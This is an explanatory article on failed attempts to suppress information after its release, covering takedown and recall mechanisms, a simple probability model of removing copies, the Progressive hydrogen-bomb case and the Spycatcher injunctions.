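# Failed attempts to suppress information after its release

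## How released information spreads and how authorities try to pull it back

Post-release suppression is any attempt to remove, restrict or re-classify information after someone outside the holder's control has it. Governments have tried it with weapons designs, spies' memoirs and diplomatic cables; film studios with the keys that unlock discs; and technology companies with source code and AI models. It differs from ordinary secrecy because information can be copied without taking the original, so a government that recovers a stolen document cannot be sure that nobody kept a duplicate. The chances of success depend mostly on how far the information has spread and which legal tools can be used against the people who now have it.

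### From known holders to permanent copies

Just after a release, often only a few known people or organizations hold copies, and the authority can telephone each of them. Later, copies pass to many unknown holders, and no complete list of recipients exists. Eventually there are permanent public copies in archives, on duplicate websites or on private shelves, and anyone who looks can find the information whatever happens to any one copy.

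Copies of a single text can be at two of these stages at once. By August 2010, the publisher St. Martin's Press had printed *Operation Dark Heart*, a memoir of the Afghan war by Anthony Shaffer, a former officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The Army had cleared the manuscript, but several intelligence agencies then objected that it contained classified information. The stock in the warehouse had one known holder, but Aftergood (2010) reported in *Pentagon Delays Publication of New Book* that review copies were already circulating and that he had obtained a couple himself.

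Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), an agency that wants to make an officially released document secret again must show that it can contact most of the holders and that the information will not spread further. For a paper record in a public archive, officials consider how long it has been open and how much researchers have used or copied it. For an online record, they consider how many times people have accessed it and in what form.

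### Court orders and the Pentagon Papers

An injunction is a court order to do or refrain from something. An interim or preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, so it is a powerful tool against the people it covers, but it covers fairly few. The US federal rule, whose wording the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 65* shares, limits an order to the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone acting in concert with them, and only if they have actual notice of it. Judge Rosenbaum (2023), writing for a federal appeals court, explained that a statute can apply to everyone, while an injunction generally applies only to people over whom the court has jurisdiction.

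Someone who bought a copy before a court order is usually free to keep it, and even to sell it. LexPlug, a collection of case summaries, describes such a ruling in *Paramount Pictures v. Carol Publishing* (1998). Booksellers had received a book before a court enjoined its publisher. Because they already owned their copies, the order did not bind them, and the publisher did not have to tell them about it.

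Contempt orders against non-parties can reach across borders, but only to a limited extent. *Civil Contempt Orders Against Non-Parties in Parallel Proceedings*, a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog, discusses a New York judge who held a non-party in contempt for helping to violate an order about litigation in Mexico. The court still needs jurisdiction over the person, and it can do little to a website operator with no presence or assets in the country.

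In US courts, an injunction that forbids publication also faces a constitutional obstacle because it is a prior restraint, a court order or official rule that forbids publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. The leading case began on 13 June 1971, when the *New York Times* started publishing material from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decision-making on Vietnam. Within days the government had a temporary order against the *Times*, but it did not bind the *Washington Post*, which began its own series on 18 June.

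On 30 June the U.S. Supreme Court, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), ruled for both newspapers by six votes to three. Its short unsigned opinion held that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" of unconstitutionality, and that the government had not met the burden of justifying one. The justices in the majority disagreed about how heavy that burden was. Black and Douglas would have allowed no restraint on the press. Brennan would have required proof, even for an interim order, that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause harm comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Stewart required direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people, and could not say that any of the documents would surely cause it.

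The spread of the papers mattered too. Douglas noted that numerous sets existed, apparently under nobody's control. White was confident that disclosure would do substantial damage, but he voted with the majority, partly because many unauthorised people already had access. He thought the power of an order against these or other newspapers to avert the damage was "doubtful at best". The presumption is strong but not absolute, and in 1979 a federal judge enjoined a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

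White stressed that a government that fails to justify an injunction may still be able to convict a newspaper for what it prints. He pointed to a statute that makes publishing classified information about codes and communications intelligence a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Douglas read the more general section of the Espionage Act, on defence information, as not covering the press, because Congress had used the word "publish" in neighbouring sections but not in that one.

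Because a prosecution rests on a statute, the government can charge people it had never heard of when the information got out. But it must be able to identify a suspect and bring them before a court, which is difficult when the leaker is anonymous or abroad. Prosecution does not remove copies, but it can limit their spread through deterrence. White thought that a responsible press might choose never to print the most sensitive papers, partly because of the criminal risk.

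### Takedown notices

Companies lean on a quicker instrument. A takedown notice is a demand that a website remove material, usually under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps:

1. The copyright owner, or an agent, identifies the work and tells the provider where the infringing copy is.
2. The provider removes the copy or disables access to it "expeditiously", and then tells the user who posted it.
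3. The user may send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court.
4. The provider restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has meanwhile gone to court.

No judge is involved unless the owner sues, so the procedure is cheap and often fast. The Copyright Office describes compliance as always voluntary, but providers comply to keep their "safe harbor", a shield against paying damages for what their users post. Copyright is also territorial, so a foreign host that fears neither US law nor a similar law at home can ignore the notice. The owner must then seek a remedy in that country.

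The notice system has gaps even within the United States. Only the copyright owner or an agent can send a notice, and copyright protects the wording of a document or the text of a program, not the facts or ideas in it. Brennan drew this distinction in 1971 when he explained why copyright injunctions were no precedent for silencing a newspaper. A notice also covers only copies that the owner has already found. In response to the common complaint that removed material has reappeared, the Copyright Office explains that the poster may have sent a counter-notice or that the new copy may be "a different instance".

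### Reclassification, duties on readers and recalls

A government can also use its classification rules to restrict information that is already out. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the basis of the current federal rules, a leak does not automatically declassify information. To reclassify information after an official release, the head of the agency must determine in writing, document by document, that doing so will prevent significant and demonstrable damage to national security. The agency must also be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

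These rules bind agencies and the people who work under them. If someone holding reclassified information has a security clearance, officials brief that person on a continuing legal duty to protect it. For holders without a clearance, the Code of Federal Regulations provides for a briefing "to the extent practicable" and a request to sign an acknowledgement. The duty mainly binds people who accepted it earlier, when they took a job or received a clearance. Others can decline to sign, and are then restrained only by any criminal law that applies.

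Recalling physical copies works best when the authority still owns them. The US government keeps ownership of all copies of its publications that it distributes to designated "depository" libraries. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the official in charge of the depository programme asked 335 libraries to destroy a U.S. Geological Survey CD-ROM about the sources of large public water supplies. According to the Government Printing Office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002), there had been 20 recalls among 230,019 titles since fiscal year 1995, most often because a title was wrong or out of date.

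According to the Government Publishing Office's *Recall of Depository Material*, librarians without a shredder must cut a recalled publication into unreadable strips, and they may not copy it first. The office's *Recall Notice* of July 2017, for historic military registers that contained personal data, required every depository library to submit a completed form, even if it did not hold the volumes.

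The Government Publishing Office's power to withdraw publications does not extend to copies that customers have bought. Under its *Withdrawal of Federal information products from the National Collection* (2024), a publication stops being government property once it is sold, and the office can only work out with the agency concerned what retrieval, if any, is feasible. Copies sent abroad under exchange treaties require separate consultation with the Library of Congress.

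An authority that does not own the copies can try to buy them, as the Pentagon did with *Operation Dark Heart*. Publishers Weekly reported that the government paid $47,500 for the first printing of 9,500 copies, or $5 a book, and that St. Martin's destroyed them at the government's request. The purchase covered the copies in the warehouse but not the review copies.

### The arithmetic of copies

A simple model shows why the last few copies are so troublesome. Suppose that *n* copies exist and that an authority removes each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all of them vanish is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

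P(all copies gone) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 400, the chance of removing every copy is about 1.8%, and on average four copies remain. At the same rate, the chance of removing every copy is about 95% with five copies and falls below 50% with 69. For an even chance of removing all 400, the authority would need to remove each copy with a probability of about 99.8%.

The model leaves out the dependence between copies, which can help either side. If all 400 copies sit on one company's server, a single decision removes them together, and the chance of success is 99% instead of 2%. The library recall was somewhat similar, since one letter went to every holder and all were obliged to obey. On the other hand, news of a removal may prompt people to save the material, so *n* grows while the authority is still removing copies.

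Anyone with a surviving copy can also make more. This is slow with a printed book but takes minutes with a digital file, so even the 2% applies only at one moment. The third omission favours the authority. A casual seeker will probably give up after a search or two without finding four copies in private drawers. A foreign intelligence service will look harder, so the value of removing the easily found copies depends on whom the authority is worried about.

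### Four aims, and the risk of attention

Suppression can have four aims, which are to ensure that no one has the information, to reduce the number of people who have it, to delay its spread, or to avoid confirming it. The same effort can succeed at one and fail at another. Removing 396 of 400 copies doesn't eliminate the information, but it may satisfy an authority that only wanted fewer people to have it. The temporary order against the *Times* only delayed its series, by about two weeks. An official who declines to say whether a leaked document is genuine may not expect to stop anyone from reading it.

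The Defense Department bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of *Operation Dark Heart* because, according to a spokeswoman quoted by UPI (2010), they contained information that could damage national security. This surely reduced the number of people who had the original text, but it did not keep the text from everyone. *Pentagon Relaxes Censorship of Afghan War Memoir* (Aftergood, 2013) found that a limited number of uncensored review copies and early sales copies had stayed in circulation.

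The effort was counterproductive in that it confirmed what the agencies considered sensitive. The replacement edition had 433 redacted passages, and anyone with both versions could compare them to see what had been removed. Aftergood had predicted in 2010 that censorship at that late date would "highlight and validate" those passages, and advised the Pentagon to do nothing. By January 2013 the government had declassified 198 of the 433, including a reference to Bagram Air Base.

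The fair way to judge an attempt to suppress information is against the aim the authority stated at the time, because almost any attempt looks successful against a modest enough aim chosen afterwards. Officials may state no clear aim or may not state the real one, but using the stated aim is still better than guessing at motives.

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. People disagree about how often suppression backfires and how often it merely slows the spread of information. Under US secrecy rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, when the National Archives has opened a record that someone declassified without authority, the responsible official must consider whether withdrawing it would significantly reduce the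 harm or would instead "draw undue attention" to the information.

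## The 1979 hydrogen-bomb article in The Progressive

In March 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a left-wing political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order stayed in force for just over six months. The government dropped its case the day after a local newspaper printed an amateur's account of the same subject, and the magazine then ran its article unchanged. By then, government witnesses had confirmed under oath that the article was broadly correct.

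### Six months of open research

The writer, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He had taken five undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. In 1978 Sam Day, the magazine's managing editor, hired him to write about secrecy in the weapons industry. *The H-Bomb Secret* (Morland, 1979) describes the result as a mosaic he put together over six months from recruitment brochures, environmental impact statements, books, interviews and his own speculation. The disputed idea was how the energy of an ordinary fission bomb sets off the much larger fusion explosion of a hydrogen bomb.

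In a law school symposium talk, Morland (2005) recalled that he had used a $500 travel allowance to visit six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components, and took the unclassified guided tours. He compared encyclopaedia articles and interviewed five prominent experts, none of whom, he said, both knew the secret and was willing to help. He worked out the secret after a veteran of the wartime bomb project made a passing remark about a published drawing. Morland's sources were open to him, but not all of them were in print, and the government suspected that someone had told him classified information.

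Morland wanted to show that secrecy let a small group of experts keep nuclear policy away from the public. His best example was from October 1978, when Congressman Ronald Dellums sent the Department of Energy a list of questions about an expected plutonium shortage. The department replied that it could not answer most of them openly and that the list itself was secret. Morland also hoped to provoke a test case against the law behind such replies.

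### Restricted Data and secrets made of public facts

Officials classify most US secrets under presidential orders, which cover the government's own information. Nuclear weapons information has its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Warren (1979), the judge's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, quotes the Act's definition of Restricted Data, which covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. On the government's reading, such information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if no official has classified it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret".

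The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. It also lets the government ask a court for an injunction before the disclosure happens. In the issue that carried Morland's article, John Buell, an editor at the magazine, wrote that early drafts of the original 1946 law would have restricted only information from government laboratories. Congress widened the category after news broke of atomic spying for the Soviet Union.

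The government went further against Morland, claiming that it could classify publicly available information if someone drew it together in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Its lawyers argued that even if the information had already been published or declassified, the court should still compare the practical effect of the scattered disclosures with that of the new article.

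This argument has some merit. A reader who finds many published statements about a weapon, some of them wrong, does not know which to believe. Warren pointed out that Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their work on the nuclear chain reaction. No nuclear physicist noticed the gap for about a year, although it seems obvious in hindsight.

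The rule has no natural limit, and a writer who has never seen a secret document cannot know which of his own conclusions the government has classified. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), a book by four scientists who took part in the case, also argues that information other people can deduce without classified sources will not stay secret, whatever its legal status. The government also enforced the rule unevenly. The magazine's lawyers counted more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had stated at least one of the three concepts the government wanted to protect, and the government had not sought an injunction or prosecuted anyone over any of them.

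### From the draft to the injunction

In February 1979 Day sent drafts to outside reviewers. They included Alexander DeVolpi, Gerald Marsh, Theodore Postol and George Stanford, who later wrote *Born Secret*. The four scientists worked at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, a government laboratory that does not design weapons. They found serious errors and a few plausible ideas that were new to them, but none of the sizes and proportions a builder would need. They could not tell how closely the diagrams matched a real weapon.

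A graduate student passed another copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print the article, and when the editors refused, he sent his copy to the Department of Energy. The editors delivered the final version to the department on 27 February and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy.

The department's general counsel telephoned on 1 March to ask the magazine not to publish. A day later an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the parts that contained Restricted Data, so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order in Milwaukee. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, complained that Warren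 had done so without reading the article.

Few people had copies at this point, and the government knew who many of them were. But the order bound only the magazine and the people connected with it. On 10 March Energy Secretary James Schlesinger telephoned editors at four large newspapers. He did this partly to stop the article from appearing elsewhere, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report quoted by DeVolpi and colleagues. When a copy turned up in Australia, an Energy Department physicist and a Justice Department lawyer flew there to investigate.

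The press was at first willing to cooperate. On 11 March the *New York Times* said a monthly magazine could tolerate "a week or two" of restraint. Two weeks later it reversed its position and accused the government of trying to intimidate the judge.

At the hearing on 26 March, Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. He said he would grant the injunction if either side refused. The magazine refused, and Knoll later remarked that the Founders had not written a mediation process into the Bill of Rights. Warren entered the preliminary injunction that day, and his formal findings are dated 28 March. He believed the injunction was the first prior restraint of its kind against a publication in the country's history.

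### Warren's "disparity of risk"

Warren thought that the article was "probably not" a "do-it yourself" guide to the hydrogen bomb, because a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists. But it might allow "a medium size nation to move faster" by sparing it some unsuccessful approaches. Only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American explosion. Warren thought that even a delay could matter, since Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons had arrived too late to affect the outcome of the Second World War.

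He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those were historical and no specific statute had covered them. He then described a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but someone could correct that later, just as a people can overthrow a dictator or repeal a bad law. Wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct.

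The argument is partly sound, because a court can lift an injunction later but can't undo publication. A judge who is unsure and expects to know more soon therefore has good reason to delay an article. The strength of that reason depends on how he uses the delay. Warren had considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him on the danger, but decided it would only add to the conflicting opinions. He heard no live testimony from the experts and relied on written affidavits.

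The larger weakness is that the argument compares the sizes of two harms and says little about their probabilities. In a simple form, the benefit of the injunction is

Expected harm averted = (P₁ − P₀) × L

where P₁ is the probability of a thermonuclear war if the article appears, P₀ is the probability if the court forbids it, and L is the loss from such a war. Warren wrote at length about L. The case turned on the difference between P₁ and P₀, which was probably very small. For the article to cause a war, a government without the bomb would have to learn something from it that it could not have found elsewhere, build the weapon sooner as a result, and then use it or provoke someone else to. If each of those three steps had one chance in ten, the whole chain would have one chance in a thousand.

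Even one in a thousand is alarming when the loss is annihilation, so the argument is hard to refute. It is also hard to limit, because with a large enough L, a judge could use the same reasoning to ban an encyclopaedia entry or a university physics course. The difference could also be zero, if other people were about to publish the same thing, or negative, if excessive secrecy makes war more likely, as Morland and Knoll believed. Warren answered that the public could debate nuclear policy perfectly well without technical details, which is a fair reply in the case of this article.

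His findings also shift from possibility to certainty. He found that the article "could" help a medium-sized nation and "could" materially shorten its work. A few paragraphs later he found that publication "will" result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage, which is roughly the standard Justice Stewart had set in 1971. Nothing in between justifies the change, and help with a weapons programme that would take years is hard to call "immediate".

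The correction that Warren counted on never came, because no higher court ruled on whether he had been right. The publisher, Ron Carbon, wrote in a 1981 reprint of Morland's article that the defence had cost almost $250,000, of which the magazine still owed $55,000. The magazine tried to recover its costs from the government, but Warren turned it down.

### How the suit confirmed the article

To obtain the injunction, the government had to show that Morland's description of a hydrogen bomb was accurate, since an inaccurate one would have done little harm. This risked confirming the secret, a problem that anyone who sues over a secret is likely to face. The government filed many of its papers under seal, and the magazine's lawyers had to obtain security clearances to read them and could not tell their clients what was in them. But some of the most revealing statements went into the open record.

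The Argonne scientists complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper in Ann Arbor, printed the letter on 24 July, on the same page as *Dubious energy relief* (1979), an editorial about President Carter's energy plan. According to the scientists, the weapons consultant Jack Rosengren said in a public affidavit that Morland's diagram showed the kind of design used in the US stockpile, and also said how well that design compared with others. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had also confirmed that the article was generally correct. The scientists wrote that bootleg copies would inevitably circulate and that the government had now certified them.

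The government's affidavits disclosed something new by confirming Morland's idea, because the same four scientists had read the draft in February and had been unable to tell whether it was right. A weapons programme that has ten equally promising ideas and can test only one at a time will, on average, test five or six to find the one that works. An official statement that a particular idea is right spares it from testing the others. The scientists doubted that Morland's article would save a country much time, but they argued that if the government's argument was correct, its affidavits had already done the damage it was asking the court to prevent.

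They also suggested that officials may have confirmed the article on purpose, to make it look more dangerous and win a precedent for prior restraint. They offered no proof, and the government made enough other mistakes that year that carelessness is the more likely explanation.

Better sealing would have helped only up to a point, because a judge who gives public reasons for suppressing a technical article can hardly avoid comments like Warren's. He wrote in his published findings that the article was more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in the public literature, and that it contained concepts vital to the operation of the bomb.

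*From classified to commonplace*, Wellerstein's history of the hydrogen-bomb secret, recounts a precedent for disclosure in court. At the 1951 spy trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, a witness described the design of the Nagasaki bomb in open court, in testimony the Atomic Energy Commission had approved. The judge asked reporters to use discretion, but newspapers soon reported the testimony widely.

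The government then drew attention to the Argonne letter as well, a technical complaint to a senator that would ordinarily have interested very few students. Glenn's subcommittee took five or six weeks to send the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified it. By then the scientists had sent copies to other members of Congress and to newspapers. The *Daily Californian*, a student paper at Berkeley, printed the letter on 13 June, although the government had threatened its editors with ten-year prison sentences and $10,000 fines. Student papers in Illinois, Wisconsin and Michigan followed. The *Michigan Daily* noted in July that the government had not carried out its threats.

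### The library shelves and the Hansen letter

In May 1979 Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a secret 1956 progress report from the Livermore weapons laboratory on an open shelf of the public library at Los Alamos, the other main US weapons laboratory. The Department of Energy closed the library and reclassified the report and a similar one, saying it had declassified them by mistake.

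The parties disagreed about how much the reports revealed. Morland recalled that the one Rotow found had no drawings or explanations, and that the government argued that a reader would need Morland's article to understand it. According to the magazine's account, printed with the article, the government later admitted in court that the two reports would have been as valuable to a bomb designer as anything Morland had written. The government may have changed its position, as Knoll complained it kept doing. In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He refused, in an opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read.

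The last disclosure came from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, to be won by the first entrant whose design the Department of Energy classified. In late August he sent Senator Charles Percy an 18-page letter that gave his own account of the bomb and accused several prominent weapons experts of having revealed secrets themselves. He mailed copies to newspapers and the department.

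Hansen wrote the letter that ended the case without having seen Morland's article. According to the magazine, he worked partly from the Rosengren affidavit, which the government had released as part of its lawsuit. Morland recalled that Hansen also cited a newspaper report on the Livermore document, which the lawsuit had provoked others to look for.

The end came quickly:

- On 30 August a newspaper in Palo Alto printed a story about Hansen's charges, with his diagram.
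- By 12 September the Department of Energy had classified the letter, and its officials were going from newspaper to newspaper trying to retrieve copies.
- On 13 September a federal appeals court in Chicago heard the magazine's appeal.
- On the evening of 15 September the government obtained a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*, which had a copy.
- On 16 September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison that the order did not cover, printed the letter in full. The *Chicago Tribune* had told the government that it intended to print parts of it too.
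- On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it would drop both cases.
- On 28 September the appeals court lifted the injunction against *The Progressive*.

The department's stated reason, that the *Press Connection* had published the information, is not entirely convincing. Morland described Hansen's design as crude and full of obvious errors, and called the letter an excuse "to throw in the towel". If he was right, publishing the letter had not released everything the government wanted to protect in his article. The government's case had also been weakening. Knoll reported that it had conceded that two of the three concepts were already public and now said Morland had got the third wrong. On appeal, it had fallen back on arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all.

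By dropping the case, the government avoided a ruling that might have struck down the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act. DeVolpi and colleagues concluded that the "born secret" reading of the Act was left intact. This was a limited success for the government, though not the aim it had stated in court. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

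### Whether the suit released more than the article

Knoll claimed that the attempt to suppress the article had disclosed "far more technical information" than the article contained. He was not neutral, but the record supports his claim fairly well. The article appeared in the November 1979 issue exactly as Morland had written it in February, including its mistakes. A month later the magazine printed a page of Morland's corrections. Some came from a court brief whose censored passages the government had agreed to release on 24 September, and others came from the Livermore report.

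Morland said in 2005 that several of the ideas the government had fought to suppress were "wrong anyway". If the magazine had published in April as planned, readers would have had a partly mistaken account by an amateur and no way to know which parts to trust. By December they had a corrected version and sworn statements from officials that the original was broadly right.

The government could reasonably say that its opponents had helped spread the information. Rotow and Hansen searched for material because they wanted to defeat the suit, and Morland chose to publish the corrections. But the government should have expected the search, since the magazine's main defence was that the information was already publicly available, and the obvious way to prove that was to find it and show it to people.

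### How much the article would have helped a state

The most careful argument about the article's value took place in ten private letters between Hans Bethe and Ray Kidder, beginning in April 1979. Bethe was a Nobel laureate in physics, and in 1950 the government had copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article he wrote. In the *Progressive* case, he gave the government an affidavit that Warren relied on. Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore who became the star witness for the defence, suspected that Bethe had signed it without seeing all the evidence. None of the letters reached the court. Morland (2002) first published them in full, in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*.

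Kidder argued that there was little or no secret left. A Soviet physicist had openly described the principle in 1976 in connection with fusion energy research. Western journals had discussed his work, and one had reported that the subject was classified in the United States and related to the hydrogen bomb. Scientists in Japan and West Germany clearly understood the idea.

Bethe replied that each of these publications held only part of the answer, and that a foreign reader would have to be "very astute" to combine them. Kidder thought that this underestimated foreign governments. He argued that any state capable of building a fission bomb already had good physicists, and that if it was seriously interested in hydrogen bombs it would set up a competent group to search the literature. The search would be systematic if the secret was as vital as three Cabinet secretaries had sworn. He rated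 as nil both the chance that such a group would miss the articles and the chance that it would read them together without deducing the principle.

Bethe accepted that this was the source of their disagreement. It was also the weak point in the government's theory about combining public facts. Combining them does add value, but the states most able to use the result are also the most able to combine the facts themselves.

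By Bethe's count, France had taken ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, despite having competent scientists and a strong desire for one. He worried less about advanced countries such as Japan than about a second tier, especially South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not quite reach the main idea on their own. Morland would be serving it to them "on a platter", after visiting installations that would never have admitted a South African or an Argentine. Bethe also feared that a government that had decided against nuclear weapons might reconsider if a hydrogen bomb began to look feasible.

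Kidder answered that a country would need a series of nuclear tests to develop a reliable bomb, and that the tests could bring sanctions or even military attack. Those risks would affect its decision far more than a magazine article of uncertain accuracy. The French delay might have had many causes, and the French did not have the Soviet disclosure to read.

Kidder's evidence about the West German scientists was a classified letter that Livermore's classification officer had written in 1977. Bethe agreed that the letter was relevant but called it "a slow leak rather than a blow-out", whereas he expected Morland's article to cause a blow-out. He granted that the publicity itself gave other countries an incentive to look into the bomb, but asked whether the government should therefore let anyone print major military secrets. Kidder said that it should not, if it could show that the information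 was both major and secret. He added that if the government was going to lose, it would have done better to allow publication without comment.

Bethe ended their last exchange with a handwritten note saying that Kidder was right about two of his exhibits, a journal article and an encyclopaedia entry, but that he still disagreed about the French. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been public for years, but Bethe seems to have conceded only the specific points in Kidder's previous letter, that the article cited the Soviet paper and that the encyclopaedia's illustrations showed something officially classified.

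Kidder was more convincing about countries with a serious weapons programme. Bethe's worry about encouraging less advanced countries is harder to dismiss, but the lawsuit increased that risk because, as Kidder observed, the government had told the world that a man with an undergraduate degree in economics had worked out the secret of the hydrogen bomb.

### From secret to schoolbook

The secret lost much of its interest once it was out. When Morland explained it at a press conference, reporters listened with what he called "polite uninterest". By 2008, when Wellerstein was writing, simple drawings of the design appeared in children's schoolbooks and all over the internet. He concluded that information had never been the main obstacle to building a hydrogen bomb. A country also needed materials, practical know-how, experience with fission weapons and a large, well-staffed nuclear industry.

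Wellerstein found that no country developed its first hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. India claimed to have tested one in 1998. He did not trace either case to Morland's article, and neither the article's critics nor its defenders have identified a weapons programme that benefited from it.

The absence of known damage is limited evidence that the article was harmless, because few countries were in a position to benefit from it and a secret programme would be unlikely to reveal which magazine had helped it. But Warren had found that publication would cause direct and immediate damage, and nearly thirty years later nobody could point to any.

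Morland's political hopes for the article mostly went unfulfilled. Many of his allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought he had been rash, and a former official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that the article had increased neither public scrutiny of nuclear weapons nor pressure for arms control. Morland partly credited publicity about the bomb's manufacturers for the later closure of a weapons plant near Denver. After the attacks of September 2001, the government's main concern became terrorists. Since terrorists could not hope to build a hydrogen bomb, officials began to worry more about the cruder fission designs of the 1940s, which had largely been public for decades.

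## British injunctions from Spycatcher to the Afghan data leak

For fifteen months from July 1987, British newspapers could not print extracts from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, although anyone in Britain could order the book by telephone from an American shop. The courts eventually ruled that an injunction was no longer justified once the information was public. But in later cases about celebrities, they kept similar orders in force on the ground that further publicity would cause more harm. From 2023 to 2025, a court order hid the existence of the Afghan data leak, which the government believed could get people killed.

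### A memoir on sale abroad

Peter Wright was a senior officer of MI5, the British domestic security service, from 1955 to 1976. He later settled in Australia and arranged to publish his memoirs there without permission. According to the European Court of Human Rights judgment *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), he alleged that MI5 had burgled and bugged embassies, that it had tried to undermine the Labour government of the 1970s, and that its former head, Sir Roger Hollis, was a Soviet agent.

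Much of this was already public. The journalist Chapman Pincher had published some of it in several books, and Wright had given a long television interview in 1984. The government had done little about either. Williams, a Cambridge law professor who lectured on the case in 1988, noted the Crown's explanation that Wright's status made the old allegations sound especially authentic.

In September 1985 the government sued in New South Wales to stop the book, relying on the duty of confidence that Wright owed his former employer. It objected to the book as a whole and refused to say which passages would harm national security. Unlike officials in the *Progressive* case, it therefore avoided confirming which parts were sensitive, but it also gave the judge little specific harm to weigh. In March 1987 he found that much of the book was no longer confidential and that the rest would do no damage.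 The government lost two appeals, the last in June 1988, when Australia's highest court held that Australian courts do not enforce another state's interests in its security service.

On 22 and 23 June 1986, the *Observer* and the *Guardian* ran short articles on their inside pages about the coming Australian trial, including some of Wright's allegations. Within days the Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, obtained temporary injunctions. On 11 July Mr Justice Millett continued them until trial. He reasoned that a temporary order would only delay the newspapers, whereas refusing one would permanently destroy the government's claim before trial. Judge Warren had drawn the same contrast between delay and permanent harm in 1979, when the harm he feared was annihilation. Millett was protecting only the efficiency of MI5, but the newspapers' story was about events long past and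 could more easily be delayed.

The injunctions named only two newspapers. In April 1987 the *Independent* and two London evening papers printed summaries of the book, and the Attorney General accused them of contempt. One judge rejected the accusation because the three papers had not been parties to the orders. On 15 July the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that anyone who knowingly published the material could be in contempt, because publication would destroy the confidentiality that the court was preserving for trial. In effect, the two orders now bound all the British media, unlike the US orders in the Pentagon Papers case, which bound only the newspapers they named.

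### What American publication changed

The day before that ruling, Viking Penguin had published *Spycatcher* in the United States. The British government did not sue there, because its lawyers advised that it would lose. By October 1987 Viking Penguin had printed about 715,000 copies and sold nearly all of them. Publishers printed another 275,000 in Canada, Australia and Ireland. British travellers brought copies home, and American bookshops willing to post the book advertised their telephone numbers in Britain. The government concluded that it had the power to ban imports but that a ban would probably not work. It did keep the book out of British bookshops and public libraries.

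The newspapers asked the courts to lift the injunctions. The first judge agreed, with hesitation, and said that orders plainly incapable of achieving their purpose would bring the courts into disrepute. The Court of Appeal proposed a compromise allowing only a very general summary of the allegations, which neither side wanted. On 30 July 1987 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, kept the injunctions by three votes to two. It also removed part of an exemption for reporting the Australian proceedings, so newspapers could not quote passages read aloud in a Sydney courtroom.

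Lord Brandon, in the majority, accepted that most of the damage had already been done. He thought the courts might still discourage other officers from writing memoirs, and that the government should have a trial before losing its case for good. Lord Bridge, a former chairman of the commission that advised on government security, answered that the case for an injunction would be no stronger at trial. He considered it absurd to grant a temporary order if a permanent one was hopeless. He compared the attempt to insulate the British public from freely available information to totalitarian censorship, and predicted that the European Court of Human Rights would condemn it.

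Bridge had the stronger argument, because the most important fact was already known in July 1987 and a trial could only confirm it.

The trial and two appeals did so. The House of Lords' *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), the law report of the final decision on 13 October 1988, records the main steps of the reasoning:

- A third party who receives information knowing it to be confidential must keep it confidential too.
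- That duty ends if the information becomes available to the general public, or if a stronger public interest requires its disclosure.
- A government, unlike a private person, must show that disclosure has harmed or is likely to harm the public interest.
- Worldwide publication had destroyed the secrecy of *Spycatcher*, so further publication could do no further damage and the injunctions should end.

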